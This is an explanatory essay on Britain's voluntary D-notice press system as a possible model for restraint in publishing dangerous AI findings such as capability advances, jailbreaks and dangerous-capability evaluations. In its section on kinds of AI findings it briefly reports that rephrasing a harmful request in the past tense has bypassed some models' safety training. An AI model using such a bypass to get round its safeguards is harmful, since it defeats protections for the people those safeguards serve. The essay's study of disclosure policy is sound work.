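# Voluntary press and science secrecy codes as a model for publishing dangerous AI findings

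## What are voluntary publication restraint and AI information hazards?

Voluntary publication restraint is an arrangement in which publishers or authors agree to withhold certain information on request, with no legal duty to do so. The best documented example is in Britain, where a committee of officials and press representatives, now called the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee, has advised editors since 1912 on what not to publish about defence and intelligence. Its DSMA notices (D-notices until 1993, then DA-notices until 2015) are general guidelines on the types of information that need protecting, and its secretary advises on particular stories. The committee tells the press that the final decision rests with the editor, who can ask for guidance and still print the story.

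Scientists have sometimes accepted similar requests, and AI researchers now face a version of the same choice. They must decide whether to publish when they find a way to make models more capable, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, or evidence that a model could help a stranger build a weapon. The older arrangements may offer lessons, but people use "secrecy" for several different things, only some of which are voluntary.

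### What counts as voluntary

Governments classify information by marking it as secret, and the law punishes people who pass it on. Classification mostly binds people who got the information from the government, but American atomic law also treats some information as "born secret", no matter who works it out.

A prior restraint is a legal order that forbids publication before it happens, usually an injunction against a newspaper. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* also counts rules that require authors to get government approval before publishing. The US Supreme Court ruled against such restraints in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) and *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). EBSCO's *Prior restraint and the Supreme Court* notes that the Court still left room for them in extreme circumstances, such as threats to national security.

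In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the activist Howard Morland, who had worked mostly from open sources. The department argued, among other things, that the material was "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created. Its case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had printed some of the data years before. Most current ideas about the weapon's design became public after the department tried to censor the article. A commenter on Kosoy's *Needed* (2020), an online appeal for a shared policy on dangerous AI results, recounts the episode by quoting Wikipedia.

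British ministers can also seek injunctions, but the DSMA Committee's *Why does the government not always do this* gives practical reasons for making voluntary requests instead. Court action costs money, takes time and attracts bad publicity, and the judge may refuse the injunction. An injunction also tends to block a whole story when officials only want an agent's name removed. This last reason applies well to science, where the dangerous part of a paper may be a paragraph on methods.

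Contractual secrecy binds people through a legally enforceable promise to an employer or business partner. It covers much of what AI companies keep to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites limited, anecdotal evidence from current and former employees of leading AI laboratories that some safety research is left unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns, or is held under a long embargo. This restraint may be voluntary for the company, but it is not for an employee under embargo.

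The remaining case is an author who decides alone to say nothing. This is voluntary, but there is no arrangement among researchers. If ten groups reach the same result and nine keep quiet but the tenth publishes, the group with the loosest standards has in effect decided for all of them. Kosoy, who works on AI safety, thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve this problem individually and wanted common guidelines on what to publish, whom to consult, and what to do with a result that should stay private. The guidelines would be entirely voluntary, with what Kosoy called "soft enforcement". People who pledged to follow them would earn some trust, and trusted people might get to see unpublished work. One reply pointed out that authors who don't buy in will just publish elsewhere.

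### Information hazards

The usual reason for asking someone to withhold information is an information hazard, or infohazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do a lot of damage, but Bostrom set it aside to focus on what to do about facts. His long list of hazards covers film spoilers as well as pathogens, and three of its entries matter most for weapons and AI.

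A data hazard is a risk posed by specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. An author can often publish the argument without these details.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without the details. Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared team needs to know, since it can work out the details itself. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to cause harm. Cutting the methods section from such a paper achieves little, because the abstract already contains the dangerous information.

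An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already known. A would-be attacker has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and publicising which one worries experts shortens that search. Nonlinear, a charity incubator that summarised the main writing on information hazards for its staff, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. The crime had long been feasible, and several people committed it once the idea had been publicised.

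Attention hazards are a problem for one of the main rules of the British system, the public-domain exemption, under which DSMA notices do not apply to information already widely available. Bostrom thinks an idea in the public domain can still do harm. The DSMA Committee concedes part of this, since it calls judgements about what is widely available "subjective" and considers how and where the information came out. But a voluntary body probably could not manage without the exemption, because editors would soon stop cooperating if they were asked to suppress what their readers had already seen elsewhere.

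Suppression can also backfire. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Nobody really knows how often this happens. According to one of the posts that Nonlinear summarises, coverage of the effect repeats the same ten or so stories, and successful suppression leaves no cases to count. *Spycatcher* and the *Progressive* case were also both public bans, so neither is good evidence about what happens when an editor accepts a quiet request.

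Bostrom lists milder responses to an information hazard than suppression. These include not looking for the information and, where the danger comes from people having incomplete information, telling them more.

### Three kinds of AI finding

A capability finding shows how to make AI systems more able, or shows that they can do something new. Inference-time scaling is a harmless example that has long been public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. This has brought large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

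That one-sentence description already contains most of the idea, which is why capability findings are mainly idea hazards. The American company OpenAI presented o1, a model built around this kind of reasoning, in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that matched it on several benchmarks. The timing doesn't prove that DeepSeek learned anything from OpenAI's announcement, but it suggests how short a lead can be. Once competent people know that a technique works, nobody can recall it by updating a server or deleting copies. Kosoy adds that research meant to make AI safer sometimes produces capability findings by accident, and that some of these are worth publishing anyway because they improve the odds of a good outcome.

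A jailbreak is an input or method that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Bengio and colleagues report that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training. A jailbreak is closer to a data hazard because it depends on particular wording. Unlike a capability finding, it can sometimes be fixed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, so restraint can end once the fix is in place. Computer security has a long-standing practice for this called coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw, then publish after a fix or an agreed delay.

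Fixes don't always work, though. Blocking one phrasing may leave similar ones untouched. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot make users install an update or recall copies already in circulation. Attackers may also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out, or seriously help with, severe harm such as a cyberattack or weapons work. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That statement contains no biological detail that would help a novice, so its main hazard, if it has one, is drawing attention to this use of AI.

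An evaluation usually has two parts, the verdict and the method testers used to reach it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on these tests as an area of mutual interest between rivals, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. A good reason to withhold the method is not by itself a reason to withhold the verdict.

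Developers know how their models did on internal tests and outsiders often don't, so a developer that withholds a bad result on safety grounds also protects its reputation. Outside checks are already scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping capable systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people) and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to about 28%. Even if the true share were that high, readers who want to check a developer's claims would have little to go on except what the developer chooses to publish.

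Withholding a finding is different from withholding the model itself, since a company can restrict a model and still publish what it learned from testing it, or do the reverse. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), the research centre CSET's notice of a *TIME* article, describes leading companies restricting access to their most capable models over fears about cybersecurity and biology. Staged release, a milder form of restriction, means publishing a model or result in steps while watching for misuse.

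### The cases and the tests

The British notices are comparable because they are the same kind of request to independent publishers and have been in use for over a century, often on matters on which the public also wants to judge the government. The physicists who kept papers on nuclear fission out of journals around 1940 resemble AI researchers with a finding about capabilities, since rivals abroad could reach the same result on their own. Around 1980, American officials asked cryptographers to submit papers for review, and in 2011 a US advisory board asked virologists to cut details from work on bird flu. Both groups resemble people who study jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, because their results can help both attackers and defenders.

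Most of the evidence comes from Britain, which may be unusual. According to the DSMA Committee's website, none of the 15 countries surveyed in 2010 had comparable arrangements.

Three tests apply to every case. The first is compliance, measured as the share of requests to withhold information that people follow. This rate depends on which cases one counts. The committee admits that some small British outlets have never followed its guidance, and a rate based only on editors who call for advice would leave them out. It would also count editors who never planned to print the detail as having complied.

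The legitimacy of a secrecy code depends on who decides what to withhold, who benefits, and whether anyone can check. The DSMA Committee's *Is the DSMA-Notice system a form of censorship?* says that a voluntary system cannot be censorship "by definition". That is fair as far as legal force goes, but it doesn't help an editor judge whether a particular request protects an agent's life or a minister's career. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that for many insiders access to secrets is the main source of their power. An AI laboratory that declares its own result too dangerous to publish has a stake in that decision. To address this, Navaie proposes a code for safety research with a four-level ladder of disclosure, a procedure for ruling on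 infohazard claims, and explicit rules against gaming the system.

The third test is leaks, meaning whether the information gets out anyway, which can happen even when everyone complies. Foreign newspapers and overseas websites are beyond the British system's influence, as the DSMA Committee's *Does the DSMA-Notice system apply to the Internet?* acknowledges, so readers in London can find a story online even if every editor there holds it. In science the more common route is independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds a withheld result without access to the original work. One comment that Nonlinear collected gives a reason to withhold even results that others will soon find. The typical criminal or terrorist, it argues, is no mastermind and may never have an idea that a good scientist would have in an afternoon, but could easily pick it up from a published paper.

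When a finding leaks matters as much as whether it leaks. A jailbreak only needs to stay secret until the developer has fixed the model. A capability finding has no such end point, so anyone withholding it has to justify each month of secrecy against what other researchers could have done with the result.

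## How does the British notice system work?

In 1912 the Admiralty and the War Office, which ran the British navy and army, wanted to stop newspapers from printing information that a future enemy could use. They put the problem to several press associations on 13 August, and the two sides agreed to set up a joint committee. According to the DSMA Committee's own history, the press representatives first asked for and received an assurance that the committee would deal only with matters that really affected the national interest.

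The committee had two joint secretaries, one from the War Office and a Mr Robbins from the Press Association, the national news agency. When either department wanted something kept out of the papers, the War Office contacted Robbins. Once the members agreed, Robbins sent the notice to London editors by hand and to provincial editors by letter or telegram. The local postmaster had to give each telegram to the editor in person.

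This suited news that only officials knew, but it didn't cover secrets that newspapers learned from other sources. Before the end of the year, the officials asked to cover those too. The press set two conditions, which the officials accepted. Each department had to name a referee whom editors could consult, and officials had to promise to ask for silence only about real secrets and to leave editors free to criticise policy. Today's rules still distinguish between secret facts and open criticism.

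The system did not operate in its ordinary form during either world war. In 1914 a Press Bureau took over the committee's functions but still used its channels to reach editors. In 1939 the government suspended the notices and introduced censorship under a Ministry of Information. "Suspended" may be slightly too strong, since Irving and Townend, writing for History & Policy, describe that censorship as based on the voluntary notices. The committee returned after both wars. In 1945 the press insisted that the government provide the secretary and pay for distribution, and Admiral George Thompson, the wartime chief censor, became secretary.

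Officials discussed giving editors a standing guide to sensitive subjects as early as 1937, but the committee did not issue one until 1971. That year, four years after a dispute over the vetting of cables nearly ended the system, it replaced all its existing notices with twelve standing ones, including one that the Australian government had requested. Each standing notice describes a category of sensitive information in general terms. Editors now make the first judgement about a story, using the notice to decide whether to publish, drop the story or ask the secretary. The committee had reduced the number of notices to six by 1993 and reduced it to five in 2000.

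The present names date from July 2015, after an independent review. The committee thought "defence" on its own was misleading, because much of its advice concerned the intelligence agencies. In February 2017 it finished modernising the wording of the five notices but kept their scope. It added cyber operations in 2021.

### The committee and the press veto

The chair of the DSMA Committee is an official, currently Paul Wyatt, the Ministry of Defence's director general for security policy. The media members choose a vice-chair to lead their side, currently John Battle, head of legal and compliance at the broadcaster ITN. The committee's membership list has five other officials, from the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and nineteen other media members, including people from the BBC, *The Times*, the *Belfast News Letter* and *The Register*, a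 technology news site.

The press side therefore has a large majority, but its real protection is that notices need its consent. A department that wants to add or change a standing notice has to send the media members a draft. No official proposal can become a notice unless the media members consent, according to the DSMA Committee's *How the system works*.

Adding a group to the notice system can take years. The notices already covered special forces and intelligence officers, but not the counter-terrorism police who worked alongside them. In 2019 the police began reviewing how they communicated national security information, and in 2021 a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, recommended that they explore joining the system. The DSMA Committee's *Incorporation of Counter Terrorism Policing into the DSMA Notice System* (2024) describes some four years of debate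 before the members unanimously agreed to include them.

The committee meets every spring and autumn and publishes its minutes, which record how the press side used its veto. By April 2024, according to the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2024), the media members had accepted the case for including the police and had drafted possible wording. They insisted that the new provision cover only threats to national security or danger to life, that the secretary use it sparingly, that the committee review it at every meeting, and that it not interfere with ordinary crime reporting. The longest-serving members could not remember a more debated issue, although the changes to the text were very small. The police now appear in a footnote in notice 3.

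The secretary handles the daily work. Geoffrey Dodds, a retired army brigadier, has held the post since November 2016. He has two part-time deputies, both retired naval officers. Dodds is on duty for two weeks in every four and each deputy for one, so editors have one person to call at any hour. The secretary is a civil servant paid from the Ministry of Defence's budget but serves both sides of the committee, and the vice-chair helps select the secretary.

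### The five standing notices

The DSMA Committee's *Standing notices* sets out five categories:

1. Military operations, plans and capabilities, such as troop movements and the readiness of units about to deploy.
2. Nuclear and non-nuclear weapons and equipment, including detailed designs and vulnerabilities.
3. Counter-terrorism forces, special forces and intelligence agencies, including their methods, encryption and cyber operations.
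4. Physical property and assets, meaning high-security military, nuclear and intelligence sites, wartime headquarters and critical national infrastructure.
5. People in sensitive positions and their families, including names, photographs and addresses.

These categories are broad, and the list of topics under each is open-ended. Notice 3 covers some operations even after they have finished. This loose drafting is less worrying for newspapers than it would be in a criminal law, because a standing notice is only a request that editors get advice before publishing. Any request to leave something out comes later and concerns a particular story.

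Each notice is meant to prevent "inadvertent" disclosure. The system is for editors who do not want to get anyone killed but may not know which detail in a story could do so. It can do little to stop a publisher who understands the danger and wants the information released.

When the standing notices are too general for an event, the secretary can issue a supplementary notice, a confidential letter to all British editors about one specific matter. These are rare. The secretary issued two between October 2023 and April 2024, both on special forces operations, and one in the following six months to protect small numbers of people deployed in the Middle East. According to the minutes of the DSMA Committee's November 2024 meeting, Wyatt explained that ships moving into position for a possible evacuation were impossible to hide, but a few reconnaissance personnel on the ground could be in danger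 if the press revealed their presence. The secretary had issued no more letters by April 2026, though one was in draft.

### From the first call to the editor's decision

A request can start in three ways. A newsroom may call the secretary about a story it plans to run, an official may hear of a story and raise a concern, or the secretary may spot something first. For the third, the DSMA Committee's *How does the DSMA-Notice Secretary know when his advice is needed?* gives the example of a forthcoming book about the SAS, the army's best-known special forces regiment.

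The notice system handles few requests for advice. The DSMA Committee (2026) counted 52 between 26 October 2025 and 17 April 2026, or about two a week. Journalists made 19 of them, officials 17 and members of the public 16. Fourteen requests were about the notice system itself, six about special forces, six about intelligence agencies and six about counter-terrorism.

The secretary then consults the department concerned. The three advisers have more than a century of military experience between them, but they can still miss a dangerous detail because governments share the most sensitive work only with people who need to know about it. In 2024 they had doubts about a manuscript on submarine operations from more than thirty years earlier. With the publisher's permission they asked naval experts, who thought that some of the retired submariners interviewed for the book had probably broken their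 obligations under the Official Secrets Act. Some of the operations were still sensitive despite the political changes since the Cold War, because the oceans were the same.

These checks can be slow. Departments aim to clear a book in about seven weeks, but experts do the work around their main jobs, and requests from courts and Parliament come first. One book took so long that the media members complained at the DSMA Committee's April 2025 meeting. According to the minutes, the lack of updates bothered them most, since publishers reserve printing and shelf space months ahead.

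The secretary can advise only on national security matters covered by the five notices. Officials do not always like this limit. In 2024 a journalist who often consulted the secretary was working on stories about Russian hacking of British computer systems, including those of the health service. Nothing in the stories raised a concern under the wording of the notices, and the secretary kept to that wording even though several departments worried about the stories' indirect effects. Wyatt backed this approach, remarking that government had many talented people who could explain why a department would rather not see something embarrassing in print. The episode is somewhat reassuring about the independence of the secretary, a retired brigadier paid by the ministry, although the account comes from the committee itself.

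If there is a real concern, the secretary looks for a change that would resolve it, such as blurring a face in a photograph. The DSMA Committee's *What action does the Secretary take?* describes this as negotiating between the newsroom and the department so that journalists can publish as much as possible without real damage.

The secretary can give advice but not rulings, and an editor may accept the advice in full, in part or not at all. Dodds said in Computer Weekly's *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom* that some journalists ignore the advice, for example by naming a person whose identity the secretary wanted protected, and that the committee has no formal recourse. Dodds added that if there were any power to punish them, "no member of the media would speak to me".

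These conversations are confidential, but the DSMA Committee warns editors that they must still obey the Official Secrets Act, whatever the secretary has advised. If a damaging detail is published by accident, the secretary may contact the editor to suggest how to avoid making things worse.

### When the information is already public

Because of the public-domain exemption, the secretary cannot advise against publication in some cases. British and American special forces often work together, and the Ministry of Defence does not release its people's personal details. Dodds told Computer Weekly that if such details come out in the United States, they are widely available and the secretary can no longer advise British editors against printing them.

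The same rule applied to a recent documentary on the 2018 nerve-agent poisonings in Salisbury. A government department that had declined to take part became worried during the final edits that the producers were about to broadcast classified decontamination techniques. It considered the subject too sensitive to explain even to the secretary, so the secretary could not advise the producers. Members of the armed forces turned out to have shot the footage, which had been online for more than eight years. According to the DSMA Committee's minutes for April 2026, the footage counted as widely available, and Channel 4 broadcast the programme.

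The word "widely" matters because information can be open to anyone and still be known to very few people. In the next two cases, reporters worked largely from material that an adversary could also have found, and the secretary still asked them to leave details out. Such details can be much more useful to an attacker when collected in one place than when scattered across the internet. This risk is close to Bostrom's attention hazard.

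### Airfield fences and running routes

In June 2025 members of the protest group Palestine Action broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base in Oxfordshire. Investigative journalists then looked at other airfields. Their photographs, along with Google Earth images and locations, showed a significant number of weak points around the perimeters, including flimsy fences and stretches with only vegetation. Families live inside these perimeters. According to the DSMA Committee's minutes for November 2025, the secretary advised against publishing the weak points and their locations because they could help someone plan another break-in.

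The editor published the story but withheld the airfields' names and locations and the parts of the images that showed vulnerabilities. Readers could still learn that the air force had poorly protected bases, and the ministry was still embarrassed. Someone planning a break-in would have had to find the gaps themselves.

The second case concerned Strava, an app on which runners share their routes. Armed forces personnel had uploaded runs from several highly sensitive sites, including Faslane, the nuclear submarine base in Scotland, and Northwood, a military headquarters near London. An adversary could use the data to find the personal details and linked social media accounts of the personnel and their families, and then try to blackmail them. A journalist discovered this, planned to publish everything except the personal details, and asked for advice. The secretary relied on notice 4, which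 covers sensitive sites, and advised leaving out anything that could reveal physical or electronic access to them. The minutes for April 2026 record the advice but not what the journalist published.

In both cases the secretary objected to details and left the main finding alone. He did the same with an earlier report, described in the DSMA Committee's minutes for April 2024, that a depth gauge had failed on a submarine carrying Britain's nuclear missiles. The failure was of wide public interest, but the report left out the actual depths, which would have been very useful to an adversary and of little value to most readers. In another case, an editor asked about American aircraft gathering at RAF Fairford. The secretary did not object to reporting them and advised only against speculating that British special forces had helped the Americans in Venezuela.

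The procedure is designed to remove a detail from a story, and the secretary usually seems to ask for that, but sometimes the story still doesn't run. Dodds gave the committee five worked examples in 2025, and in all of them except the airfields, the story did not run at the time. Dodds picked these cases to illustrate the system, in a year with 99 requests for advice, so they don't show how often editors drop a story, but they do suggest that it isn't an isolated event.

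Two of the four involved people whom publicity might have endangered: British personnel serving overseas, and Afghans whose personal details the government had accidentally released after they applied for help. In another, a journalist had written about how the intelligence agencies gathered evidence against two Britons accused of spying for China. The secretary advised leaving out every method and technique. The journalist revised the draft, got further comments and accepted the advice, but the article never appeared, probably because it was mainly about those methods and little was left to print. A paper on a new way to make AI models more capable could have the same problem, because the method is usually its main content.

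The remaining case is harder to defend. A police officer was on trial for murder after shooting Chris Kaba, and there was speculation that other armed officers would give up firearms duties if he was convicted. The government put an army unit on standby. Journalists who knew of the plan decided not to report it, and the jury then acquitted the officer. Notice 1 lists contingency planning, but its stated purpose is to keep military information from an adversary. The concern in the minutes was that early publicity might inflame tensions at home.

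## How often do British editors comply, and what gets out anyway?

Nobody publishes a compliance rate for the British notices, but the DSMA Committee's secretary publishes a short digest after each six-monthly meeting. It gives the number of requests for advice, who made them and what they were about. The figures for the five half-years to April 2026 are as follows.

| Half-year ending | Requests | From media | From officials | From the public | About cyber | Supplementary notices |
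|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 73 | 26 | 34 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| October 2024 | 54 | 24 | 22 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| April 2025 | 40 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 59 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 52 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

A request for advice can be a newsroom checking a draft, an official worried about a forthcoming book, or a member of the public asking what a D-notice is. Journalists made 108 of these 278 requests and officials made 111. Thirty-three requests were about the notice system itself. The DSMA Committee's digests list topics but not outcomes, so they don't show how often editors took the advice. The totals also differ slightly between records, with 70 in the minutes where the digest has 73, and 53 where it has 54.

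Whenever the DSMA Committee gives a ten-year average for half-yearly requests, the new count is below it. In April 2026 the count was 52 and the average was 65. The average has fallen from 83 in April 2024 as busier years have dropped out of the ten-year period, but it is a rough figure at best. It rose from 79 in October 2023 to 83 six months later, even though the new half-year's 73 requests were below both averages. If the method stayed the same, a half-year with almost no requests must have dropped out of the period, which seems unlikely.

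In April 2025, the DSMA Committee tried to explain the second-lowest count in ten years. It noted that activity had been highest during British operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that President Trump's first hundred days back in office were dominating the news. That explanation was harder to sustain a year later. According to the committee's minutes, the chair described one of the busiest periods on record, yet requests had fallen slightly and fewer of them were substantive. The press members were surprised that there hadn't been more. There may have been few dangerous stories, or some reporters may have stopped asking, and the count would be the same in either case.

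The DSMA Committee added cyber operations to the notices in 2021 and had received only 14 requests about them by April 2025. Five came in the six months to October 2023 and nine in the six months to October 2024. According to the committee, six of those nine came from one journalist, the reporter who was asking about Russian hacking, so the cyber column's drop to zero in the next six months mostly reflects that reporter no longer asking. The low total means either that cyber stories rarely touch on what the notices cover or that cyber reporters rarely think of consulting the committee.

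Supplementary notices are even rarer, with only three in two and a half years. This may be partly because a letter to every editor in the country draws attention to its subject, which is Bostrom's attention hazard. The letters can also leak. Spinwatch's *Revealed rebranded D-Notice committee issued two notices* disclosed the contents of two, both marked private and confidential, about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. The committee claims that its 2024 letter on a possible evacuation from Lebanon succeeded, because "the story of concern was not repeated". That wording suggests the story had already appeared somewhere and the letter stopped it from spreading.

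The committee's latest figures run to April (DSMA Committee, 2026). It planned to meet again on 12 November 2026. It did not publish the previous autumn's minutes until 20 December, more than five weeks after the meeting.

### Where "90 percent" comes from

Declassified Australia's *Lifting the Secrecy Around Plans to Censor Journalists* reports that the British committee estimated that 90 percent of the UK's media comply with its notices. This is the compliance figure people usually quote. It comes from papers about a meeting on 2 November 2022, when Dodds briefed Australian officials who were considering a notice system of their own. The Australian departments eventually had to release the papers under freedom of information law, which does not cover the British committee.

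Taken at face value, that is a share of outlets. It would count a small website and the BBC equally, and it doesn't specify how to count an outlet that follows nine pieces of advice and rejects the tenth. *Files Expose Britain's Secret D-Notice Censorship Regime* (Klarenberg and Evans, 2025) gives two other versions. One is a "90% + success rate", quoted from the released files, which sounds more like the share of advice that was followed. The other, which is the fullest quotation, concerns attitudes. In it, Dodds indicated that about 90 percent of the media "view the DSMA System positively". Evans also wrote the Declassified Australia article, so the two accounts are not independent.

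The number could therefore be the share of outlets that comply, the share that approve, or the share of advice that works. It is probably best treated as an experienced official's impression of how many outlets cooperate, and it is weak evidence that editors follow nine pieces of advice in ten.

The article by Klarenberg and Evans first appeared in The Grayzone, which is openly hostile to the notices, and readers should treat its commentary with more caution than its quotations. For example, the "apologies" listed in committee minutes are from journalists and officials who missed the meeting, but the article presents them as journalists saying sorry for their stories.

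Petley's *The State Journalism is in* quotes minutes from November 2013 that give an even higher number. In them, the committee agreed that "99% of the media remained committed" to the system. There is no mention of a survey in the minutes, and an editor can be committed to the system and still reject its advice on a particular story. The committee was discussing the *Guardian*'s publication of documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which should have made it clear that the percentage of committed outlets matters little when one of the others has the story.

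Between 1997 and 2008 the committee's secretaries wrote to editors 30 times, or fewer than three times a year, about what they judged to be breaches. This is a minimum, because a secretary had to notice a breach and think it worth a letter, and a secretary who depends on editors' goodwill has reasons to let minor breaches pass.

Dodds told the Australians much the same. When asked whether journalists ever published against advice, he replied, "Yes but very rarely", and added that those who did tended to be "extreme" organisations outside the mainstream media. Together with the 30 letters, his answer is fair evidence that large British news organisations seldom reject advice outright once they have it. But this evidence is the committee's own account of itself, and it covers only the cases the committee knew about.

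### The editors who never ask

Counting only the editors who ask for advice can overstate compliance. Suppose that in one year 40 editors with sensitive stories ask for advice and 36 follow it, a compliance rate of 90 percent. If another 20 editors with similar stories published the sensitive details without asking, compliance among all 60 would be 36 out of 60, or 60 percent. A secretary who counted only the editors who asked would report 90 percent in both cases.

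Some of the unseen cases would instead raise the compliance rate. An editor who reads notice 5 and removes an officer's address without calling anyone has done what the committee wanted. Ten more such editors would bring the rate to 46 out of 70, or about 66 percent. If six of the original 36 had never intended to print the sensitive detail, the advice changed what 30 editors did. The number of editors whose decisions changed would be the most useful figure for evaluating the system, but nobody collects it.

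Klarenberg and Evans cite one estimate, from Ian Cobain's book *The History Thieves* (2016), that British reporters voluntarily submit 80 to 90 percent of the stories they believe could interest the committee. If editors then followed 90 percent of the advice, they would handle between 72 and 81 percent of those stories as the secretary wished. This range is rough because both percentages are uncertain. It also leaves out reporters who never suspect that their story is sensitive, the people the notices are supposed to help.

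Even a high compliance rate may not protect a fact that many newsrooms know. If ten newsrooms have it and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. Real editors' decisions are not independent, though. An editor is more willing to hold a story while rivals are holding it too, and has little reason to keep holding it once one of them prints it. The silence can therefore last longer than this calculation suggests, then end within hours once one newsroom publishes.

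The requests also vary widely in importance, but a compliance rate counts them equally. There were only 37 requests in the half-year to April 2023, apparently the lowest count in a decade. Yet Klarenberg and Evans quote minutes from that month in which a deputy secretary described some of the material as the most sensitive he had seen since joining. One success or failure in that half-year might have mattered more than all the others combined.

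### Publication abroad

Prince Harry's first tour in Afghanistan is a rough example of how an agreement to withhold news can break down. In May 2007 the army dropped a plan to send him to Iraq because publicity had made him and the soldiers around him a target. When he went to Helmand province that December, British editors agreed not to report it until he was safely out. In return, the Ministry of Defence gave them interviews and film to use afterwards.

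The blackout was a separate agreement between the ministry and editors, made for one deployment, and not a D-notice. The two are easy to confuse. Glenton (2025), in *Australia wanted to adopt UK-style state 'censorship'*, lists the prince's deployment to Afghanistan among the subjects in the committee's released files, but that list starts in May 2011, so it must refer to his second tour, in 2012 and 2013.

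For about ten weeks, the British press kept its agreement not to report that Prince Harry was serving in Afghanistan. An Australian magazine, *New Idea*, printed the story in January 2008, apparently without knowing about the embargo, and hardly anyone noticed. The Drudge Report, an American website, ran it on 28 February. The Ministry of Defence confirmed the story the same day, and the army brought the prince home.

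As far as anyone could tell, compliance inside Britain was complete, and the secret still came out early. For weeks after *New Idea* printed the information in English, the prince went on serving in Helmand without the wider world finding out. That supports a strict reading of "widely available" in the public-domain exemption. If British editors had treated one obscure magazine item as releasing them, the tour would have ended in January.

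Dodds told the Australians that, in the main, overseas publication of British security information "rarely happens". That is plausible for most of what the notices cover, since foreign readers have little interest in a British officer's home address. The protection is weakest for secrets that do interest them, such as those about a prince, because a British request gives foreign editors no reason to hold back.

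### Defiance at home

Dodds asked British editors to seek advice before naming Christopher Steele, a former officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Steele had compiled the file of allegations about Donald Trump and Russia that BuzzFeed published in January 2017. The *Wall Street Journal* named him, and much of the British press did so within about a day.

Once a large American newspaper had printed the name, British editors could fairly argue that the exemption applied. The secretary was asking them to withhold a name that their readers could already find on their phones. People usually treat this as a case of editors ignoring a notice, and in a sense they did, but it is better evidence of how fast foreign publication can overtake a request than of how willing British editors are to expose an intelligence officer.

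A clearer refusal came from a small investigative website. In late January 2022 it published an article about British military support for Cameroon's government. The article named a special forces officer who had drafted a crisis management doctrine for the country's president. Two weeks later a deputy secretary of the committee emailed the site, asking it to remove the name and suggesting "a British Officer" instead. He cited notice 5 and the safety of the officer and his family.

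Declassified UK's *Why we refused to comply with the D-Notice committee* gives the editor's reasons for naming the officer. The editor thought it was in the public interest because the officer's role was political and tied him to the survival of a dictatorship. The Cameroon High Commission had already announced that he had received a presidential medal, and a news website had described his work there. Declassified had also given the ministry's press office the details of the story before publication, and the ministry had not sought an injunction.

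Both sides have a point. The name was already public in two places, but neither was widely read, and an investigative article that gathered the details might have made the officer easier to find. The nature of the request is also unclear. The deputy secretary called it "informal" advice, and Dodds then corrected this to "formal". The editor wondered whether it was a notice sent to a single outlet, which would have made it the first notice sent to anyone since January 2019. A count of breaches could classify this episode as publishing without asking, as refusing advice, or as neither.

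Dodds later gave the Australians the site as his example of an outlet that goes against advice. When it complained about being called extreme, he denied having put it in that category. Declassified Australia reports that he had also told the Australians that the public interest was "of no concern when issuing advice". The system leaves that judgement to the editor, so some refusals are consistent with the system's design. An editor who hears the security case, weighs it against the public interest and publishes has used the discretion that the committee promises, but still lowers the compliance rate.

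### Leaks from officials

Several of the recent disclosures came from government itself. The ministry once mistakenly sent Declassified UK a ministerial brief in reply to a freedom of information request, and the site published it. In 2024 a military facility in Hereford advertised a routine job in its stores. According to the DSMA Committee's minutes, the advertisement indicated the post's vetting status and gave the name and telephone number of the supervisor, a serving soldier. The secretariat spotted the advertisement while scanning the news and told the authorities.

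Other insiders talk on purpose. In November 2025 Dodds told the DSMA Committee that more members of the special forces were intentionally giving up their anonymity. He speculated that this might be connected with prosecutions over the Troubles in Northern Ireland and with the public inquiry into alleged unlawful killings in Afghanistan. A notice to editors can't stop insiders from disclosing information. At most it can persuade the press not to repeat what an official has accidentally disclosed, as happened for a time with the release of Afghan applicants' details.

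The system failed in a different way with the documentary on the Salisbury poisonings, because the dispute never reached the point where an editor could comply or refuse. The producers had invited the relevant departments to take part about 15 months earlier. One declined, and the Home Office contacted the secretary on its behalf only during the final edits. Even then, the department felt unable to explain its worry to him.

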